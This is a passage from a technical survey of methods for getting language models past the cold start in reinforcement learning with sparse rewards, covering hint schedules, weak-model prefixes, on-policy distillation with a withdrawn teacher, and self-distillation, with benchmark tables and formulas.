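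Some of the loss in the larger experiment could be due to less practice on hard problems, which make up only about a fifth of the prompts in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding prefixes to that mixture makes the share of unprefixed hard problems even smaller, and the model solved far more of them.

Leaving out the easy problems also has drawbacks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that language models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems improved mainly on the easier ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve, but after too much of this training, the model lost the ability to solve easy problems.

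The same pattern appeared in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was first trained on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained using GRPO with a reward for naming the digit correctly. When GRPO used mostly rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. When it used mostly common digits, or equal numbers of each, pass@k fell. A network that started from random weights did not show this decline.

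Nguyen and colleagues think that earlier training makes a network keep the features it already has, which suit the common cases. This would also help to explain the conflicting results. Models have little to forget in an unfamiliar task, so progress on hard examples is easy to see, but in mathematics, which they have practised extensively, forgetting can hide that progress.

A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) most clearly demonstrates the missing link between easy and hard problems. Each problem required a short series of decisions, with 16 options for each. The policy was initially good at 32 kinds of decision and had no preference among the options for another eight. Easy problems contained only the familiar kinds. Every hard problem contained four of the unfamiliar ones, so the chance of guessing all four was 1 in 65,536.

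After three passes through the training problems, GRPO solved 99.1% of new easy problems and 0.0% of hard ones. The easy problems couldn't help because they never involved the decisions the policy had to learn. Phan and colleagues designed the simulation this way, so it shows what can happen when the skills don't overlap, but not how often this happens with real training sets.

### Hints that grow after failures

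Their own method, RGPO, solved 99.5% of the hard problems in the simulation. It begins with one pass through the training set without hints and then adjusts the amount of help for each problem:

1. The program divides the reference solution into equal segments.
2. If all of the model's unaided answers to a problem fail, the next pass reveals one more segment. If any succeeds, the next pass reveals one fewer.
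3. When there is a hint, the model makes some further attempts with the hint, its previous answer and that answer's score in the prompt.
4. The program keeps a hinted answer only if it earns more than every unaided one, and then trains the model to produce that answer from the original problem without the hint.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the unaided answers continues throughout. POPE, by contrast, also applies reinforcement learning to the hinted attempts and relies on the model to transfer what it learns.

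Suppose that an unaided answer succeeds with probability p and a hinted one with probability s. With K unaided and K_g hinted answers, the chance of finding at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

If the same number of answers were all unaided, it would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{K+K_g}$$

Phan and colleagues used four answers with hints and four without. If the unaided success rate p is 1% and the success rate with a hint, s, is 20%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 61%, compared with 8% for eight unaided answers. If a misleading hint lowers s to 0.5%, the chance is about 6%, slightly worse than without hints. Hints make a success more likely exactly when s is greater than p. With four unaided answers, the number of revealed segments tends to fall once p is above about 16%.

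They also analysed training time in a simplified model with one right and one wrong answer. If strong enough hints succeed with at least some fixed probability, the expected time to learn grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the initial success rate. Without hints, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For a success rate of one in a million, 1/p is a million and its logarithm is about 14, ignoring the constants in both bounds.

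In the simulation, an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run passed the test in step 4. These were enough because the same decisions recurred in many problems, so each success made others more likely. The test was essential because the reference solutions were deliberately wrong about three of the eight unfamiliar decisions. When the program kept every hinted answer, the policy solved only 12.8% of the hard problems. A policy trained entirely with the full solution in view learned to copy the final answer, and without the solution it did no better than chance.

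In real mathematics, a correct final answer is weaker evidence of a good solution. One of the accepted answers that Phan and colleagues print includes an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers before reaching the right result. Training on it would reinforce that reasoning too.

With Qwen2.5-3B and eight answers per problem for both methods, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 16.1% for the starting model. Nearly all of the gain came from the three easier benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, RGPO scored 5.1% and GRPO 4.3%, so RGPO helped little on the problems that most resemble a cold start.

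### Prefixes from weaker models

POPE and RGPO take their hints from reference solutions. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues took them from Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the Qwen2.5-7B they were training with GRPO. They began 20% of the prompts with Gemma's partial solutions, cutting each one where Qwen's uncertainty about how to continue dropped most sharply.

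The table gives average success rates over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| GRPO with prefixes from Gemma-2-2B | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| GRPO with prefixes from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.9 | 67.2 |

GRPO made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 128 attempts. The prefixes from Gemma-2-2B undid more than half of that loss.

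To test whether the advice itself was responsible, Shen and colleagues had another language model rate 200 prefixes from each source. Most of the small models' prefixes either gave no real guidance or were misleading. Those from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a close relative of the model in training, gave better advice but helped less.

The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. With Gemma prefixes on half of the prompts instead of a fifth, the success rate over 128 attempts was 67.9%, almost the same as without prefixes, but with prefixes on every prompt it was 68.5%. The model could also solve many of the problems from the start, so the experiment did not test a cold start. When unaided success is close to zero, Phan and colleagues' formula suggests that even a poor prefix could help, as long as the model sometimes succeeds from it.

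## Household and shopping agents: a teacher that scores each token and then withdraws

Prefixes and hints require a written solution to every problem. That is awkward for an agent that has to find a mug in a kitchen, clean it and put it away, because a stored solution stops fitting as soon as the agent opens a different cupboard. A teacher model can still help, since it can assess whatever the student writes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student makes the attempt and the teacher scores every token of it. The method is close to kickstarting, but the score takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient:

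$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here y_t is the token the student generated, s_t is the prompt and all the text before that token, π_T is the teacher and π_S is the student. A token gets a positive advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did. On average, the update reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The teacher only scores the student's attempt, in a single pass, which takes less compute than generating one.

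Suppose a student has to work out 3 + 4 × 5. It adds first and writes "7 × 5 = 35", although the correct answer is 23. If this text were three tokens long, the scores might look like this:

| Student's text | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| × 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| = 35 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The 7 receives nearly all of the penalty. The wrong final answer gets a slightly positive score, because 35 is correct after "7 × 5". *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, has a real example. A student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer.

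With an outcome reward, GRPO would give all three tokens the same advantage, about −0.38 if one of the group's eight answers was correct and zero if none was. Imitating an expert's text would teach the student to begin with 4 × 5, but not what to do after writing 7.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so the gradient is weak in a severe cold start, when the student rarely takes the correct action. Suppose that at one step of the corridor the teacher gives the correct action a probability of 0.99. If the student gives it 0.5, the gradient is about 1.15 from on-policy distillation and 0.49 from kickstarting's cross-entropy. If the student gives it 0.001, the distillation gradient falls to 0.011, but the cross-entropy gradient rises to 0.99 because it covers every action, whether or not the student takes it. This is one reason to train the student on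 some of the teacher's text first, as Thinking Machines generally did.

### What the savings include

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 worked solutions, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with further supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure assumes that the worked solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the compute a teacher would use to write them. Both figures extrapolate a trend, because nobody ran the longer supervised training. They include the teacher's scoring but not the first 400,000 solutions or the teacher's own training.

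The Qwen3 technical report compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, both starting from a supervised model at 55.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800, not counting the hours spent training the teacher.

In its own comparison, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, the company estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute. But the teacher came from the reinforcement learning run, so anyone without such a teacher would have to do that run first, then use another 1% or 2% of its compute on distillation. The experiment measures how fast a model can copy a skill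 that another model has already found. Thinking Machines likewise describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut once they have been found.

### A weight that shrinks as the student catches up

As in kickstarting, the reward has to take over from the teacher at some point. *Guide, Then Let Go* proposes a rule for when, called *gap-adaptive teacher scheduling* (GATS), and tests it on three text-based environments:

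- In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in up to 50 turns. *TurnOPD* (2026) lists its commands, which include going to a place, opening a container, and cleaning or heating an object. The reward is 1 for finishing the chore and 0 otherwise.
- In WebShop, the agent has 15 turns to find and choose a suitable product in an online shop.
- In ScienceWorld, it has 30 turns to carry out a task from the primary-school science curriculum.

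An untrained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 14.8% of the familiar kinds of chores in ALFWorld, 10.9% of the familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 0.26% of the WebShop tasks. At that rate, about 98% of groups of eight WebShop attempts would contain no success.

The researchers first trained a smaller model on each environment with GRPO and froze it as the teacher. The student then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\ 0\right)$$

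The first loss rewards finished tasks, and the second contains the teacher's token scores. M_T is the teacher's average success rate over the last five updates of its own training. M_S,t is the student's average over its previous five updates. With a teacher at 60%, the weight λ is 1 when the student never succeeds, 0.75 when it succeeds 15% of the time and 0.25 at 45%. When the student's average reaches 60%, the program permanently removes the teacher and continues with GRPO alone, even if the student's success rate later falls.

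The rule came from a preliminary test on ALFWorld. The researchers trained eight checkpoints of a 3B student, ranging from weak to strong, for 15 more updates each, once with GRPO alone and once with a 1.5B teacher's scores added at full weight.

| Who was ahead at the start (points) | Student's final success rate with the teacher, compared with GRPO alone (points) |
|---|---|
| Teacher by 41.3 | 14.1 higher |
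| Teacher by 31.7 | 6.0 higher |
| Teacher by 19.0 | 5.2 higher |
| Teacher by 14.3 | 3.4 higher |
| Teacher by 9.6 | 2.2 higher |
| Student by 0.8 | 3.0 lower |
| Student by 4.0 | 11.7 lower |
| Student by 9.9 | 20.8 lower |

The teacher's benefit shrinks as the student catches up, and becomes a loss at about the point where the student performs as well as the teacher. The test provides less evidence about how fast the teacher's weight should fall, because it tried only full weight and no teacher. A small weight might still have been harmless once the student had caught up.

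### Four ways to use a small teacher

The main experiments compared five kinds of training over 150 updates. One used the outcome reward alone, and the other four added the teacher. Fixed guidance kept the teacher's weight at 1, ATOD faded it on a preset schedule, and GATS withdrew it as the student caught up. SOD adjusted the teacher's influence according to how much the two models disagreed, but never removed it. SOD's averages were within about three points of those for fixed guidance, so the tables below omit it. The first table gives success rates in percent for a 7B student with a 1.5B teacher on familiar kinds of tasks.

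| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (7B student) | 14.8 | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| Outcome reward alone | 63.0 | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Fixed guidance | 55.2 | 61.2 | 18.5 |
| Preset fading (ATOD) | 75.0 | 68.5 | 27.3 |
| Adaptive withdrawal (GATS) | 84.4 | 76.3 | 48.4 |
| The 1.5B teacher itself | 53.6 | 63.8 | 12.8 |

The next table averages these results with those on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, for all three pairs of models.

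| Teacher and student | Teacher | Outcome reward alone | Fixed guidance | Preset fading | Adaptive withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| 1.5B and 14B | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| 3B and 7B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

A 1.5B model can teach one almost five times its size here because the small model had already been trained on these tasks and the large one hadn't. On WebShop, the teacher succeeded 63.8% of the time and the untrained student almost never did. The student could therefore learn useful things from the teacher early on, such as which commands work and in what order, even though it could eventually become much better than the teacher. The student also needed the teacher only briefly. For this pair, GATS removed the teacher after 52 updates on ALFWorld and after 29 on each of the other two benchmarks.

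With fixed guidance, the student in every teacher-student pair finished within two points of the teacher's average, whatever the student's size. In the training curves for the 3B teacher, fixed guidance beat GRPO with only the outcome reward early on, then levelled off near the teacher's score while GRPO caught up.

A simplified calculation shows how the teacher can impose such a ceiling. Suppose the student maximises its success rate minus λ times its KL divergence from the teacher, measured over whole attempts. The best policy then makes every successful attempt e^(1/λ) times as likely relative to the failed ones as it is under the teacher. If the teacher succeeds with probability s, the student's best success rate is

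$$\frac{s\,e^{1/\lambda}}{s\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - s}$$

With the ScienceWorld teacher's 12.8% and λ = 1, this ceiling is about 28%, below the 38% achieved with the outcome reward alone. Cutting λ to 0.25 raises the ceiling to 89%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the actual training rescales rewards and averages over tokens, but they show why a student can do worse with a weak teacher at full weight than with no teacher.

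### Does the rule beat a good timetable?

ATOD did worse than the outcome reward alone with both 1.5B teachers. It had done much better in its original paper, *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which used teachers larger than their students. There, a 1.7B student with a 4B teacher averaged 71.6% on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions, compared with 68.9% for the teacher, 64.9% for pure distillation and 40.3% for GRPO. ATOD lowers the teacher's weight linearly but keeps a small weight to the end to stop the student from drifting. This probably does little harm when the teacher is about as good as the student will ever be, but much more when the student could far surpass it.

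ATOD also weights some turns more heavily than others, so it isn't a clean test of preset fading. *Guide, Then Let Go* includes a cleaner test that changes only the schedule for λ. With the 1.5B teacher and 7B student, GATS averaged 69.7% on familiar tasks. A linear fade to zero averaged 68.3% when it took 20 updates, 59.6% when it took 40, 63.3% for 60 and 63.5% for 80.

The 20-update fade scores close enough to GATS that chance could explain the difference. Each test result comes from 384 attempts by a single trained model, which gives a standard error of up to about 2.5 points before counting any variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since success on ScienceWorld went from 47% to 30% and back to 45% as the fade lengthened from 20 to 40 to 60 updates. There is little evidence that GATS beats a well-chosen fade schedule, but it has the practical advantage of not requiring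 a search for one.

In some results, dropping the teacher abruptly works better than fading it out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on three kinds of logic puzzle with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. After 60 updates of pure on-policy distillation, they switched to the outcome reward alone. This averaged 80.6%, above the teacher's own 59.9%. Gradual fading averaged 68.9%, distillation throughout 53.9%, and GRPO throughout 49.4%.

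One of the three was a set of puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The base model solved 0.4% of these, and GRPO alone reached 28.1%. Distillation raised single-attempt success only to 50.5%, but the student solved 99.4% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. The outcome reward therefore had successes to reinforce on nearly every puzzle, and the two-stage method reached 92.6%. In mathematics, where the teacher had much more training, the two-stage method was statistically tied with the three strongest alternatives.

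An abrupt switch does not always work best. In Tan and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, switching halfway through training did worse than fading. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, keeping the teacher at full weight for 80 updates and then stopping averaged 57.2%, the lowest of the schedules tried. Under GATS, the same student had overtaken its teacher after 29 to 52 updates, so the 80-update schedule probably held it back well past that point. Li and colleagues' student, by contrast, was still behind its teacher when they switched. They also found that the student's score at the switch largely determined its final score, which favours timing the switch by progress instead of by a fixed number of updates.

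In long tasks, the teacher reads the student's earlier turns before scoring the later ones, and if those earlier turns went wrong, the teacher may do no better than the student from that point. Tan and colleagues found that the two models disagreed less in later turns even though the student remained uncertain. Agreement late in an attempt is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned what to do. ATOD gives a turn more weight if either the disagreement or the student's uncertainty is high.

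### Who pays for the teacher?

*Guide, Then Let Go* gives every student the same number of attempts in its comparisons, but this doesn't account for the compute used to train the teacher. For the 3B teacher and 7B student, the paper also compares success during training at equal total GPU-hours, including those for training and running the teacher. GATS still leads the outcome reward by 13 points on ALFWorld, 13 on WebShop and 18 on ScienceWorld. The paper does not report this comparison for the 1.5B teacher.

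A more basic limit is that each teacher learned from the same sparse reward. GRPO had to get a small model through the cold start before that model could help a larger one, and it also took the 7B student from 0.3% to 61.2% on WebShop without a teacher. In these experiments, the cold start was a serious delay, and the teacher shortened it. If no model that was practical to train ever succeeded at a task, GATS would have no teacher.

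The students were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues list Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation, but this doesn't show that the withdrawal rule works at their scale.

### Inserting a success only where every attempt failed

Some methods put a teacher's finished solution among the student's own attempts, which requires no live teacher. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, do this selectively. For a group of N answers with S correct, they estimate the student's success rate as

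$$c = \frac{1 + S}{2 + N}$$

With eight answers, c is 0.1 if all fail and 0.2 if one succeeds. The program starts with a threshold of 0.15, so it intervenes only when all eight fail. It replaces one of the failures with a stronger model's solution, which it has checked for correctness. The group now contains a success, so the remaining seven answers get a negative advantage instead of zero, and a separate imitation term makes the inserted solution more likely. Around a chosen point in training, the threshold falls below 0.1, and the program never intervenes again.

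Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 3B model and six mathematics benchmarks, adding them to an existing method that scored 24.9% on average. Inserting a solution into every group lowered the average to 23.8%, while inserting one only into groups where every attempt had failed raised it to 28.9%. A solution seems to do more harm than good when it replaces a useful attempt on a problem the student can already handle.

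Ending the insertions lowered the score slightly in these short runs, to 27.6%, but in longer runs without a cut-off, the student's outputs became more and more random and training collapsed. The student never solves some problems, so without a cut-off the program would keep inserting text unlike anything the student writes.

Unlike GATS, this method evaluates each problem separately, so a student can get help with one problem but not another. However, someone must choose the cut-off in advance. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once and tested only mathematics. They advise treating differences of about a point on a single benchmark as noise.

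### Spending the outcome reward on the stronger model

Problems with checked answers are often scarce, so it matters which model trains on them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, looked for the best way to train a 1.7B model using a fixed set of mathematics problems. They compared training it directly with GRPO against training a larger model first and transferring what it learned to the smaller one. In the transfer, the student first learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text, then switched to on-policy distillation on its own text.

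| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Transfer from an 8B model without GRPO | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Transfer from an 8B model trained with GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, without the stage on the teacher's text | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, without on-policy distillation | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Without its own reinforcement learning, the larger 8B teacher produced a worse student than direct GRPO did. The ordering was the same when a 70B Llama model taught an 8B one. Skipping the training stage on the teacher's text lowered the MATH score by 1.7 points. This fits the corridor calculation, since on-policy scores are of little use for tokens the student rarely writes.

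Training through the 8B teacher took about four times as much compute as direct GRPO. Giving direct GRPO about four times its original compute raised its MATH score to only 76.1%, so extra training alone didn't close the gap. Sang and colleagues still claim only that their method makes the best use of checked problems, because it also needed 1.5 million solutions written by teachers.

Outcome reward became more useful to the student after the transfer. In a version that held back half the problems, the student scored 75.4% on MATH after the transfer and 78.5% after GRPO on the held-back problems. The same amount of GRPO on problems it had already seen gave only 75.7%.

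This advice appears to conflict with GATS, which trains the small model first, but the two have different aims. Sang and colleagues want a small model that takes little compute to run, while GATS uses a small model to reduce the compute needed to get a large one started. In both cases, one model has to learn from the outcome reward before it can teach the other.

### A model that teaches itself

When a correct solution is available, a model can act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a problem unaided. A frozen copy of the same model, with the reference solution in its prompt, then gives its probabilities for each next token in that attempt, and the student learns to match them. POPE and RGPO also show the model part of a solution, but they need it to write a successful answer with that help, whereas the frozen copy only has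 to assign higher probabilities to better continuations than to worse ones.

On three mathematics competitions, a 1.7B model improved from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, compared with 37.7% for GRPO. The student made one attempt per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO made eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Within 100 updates, more than half of GRPO's batches gave no gradient. For the 4B and 8B models, the best checkpoints beat GRPO's by less than a percentage point, and the checkpoints after 100 updates were slightly worse than GRPO's best.

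The teacher's scores were also unexpectedly biased toward stylistic words, such as the connectives between reasoning steps. These words often produced larger differences than the mathematics did, and they dominated training until Zhao and colleagues capped each token's contribution. The method also still relied partly on a more powerful model, which had written the reference solutions.
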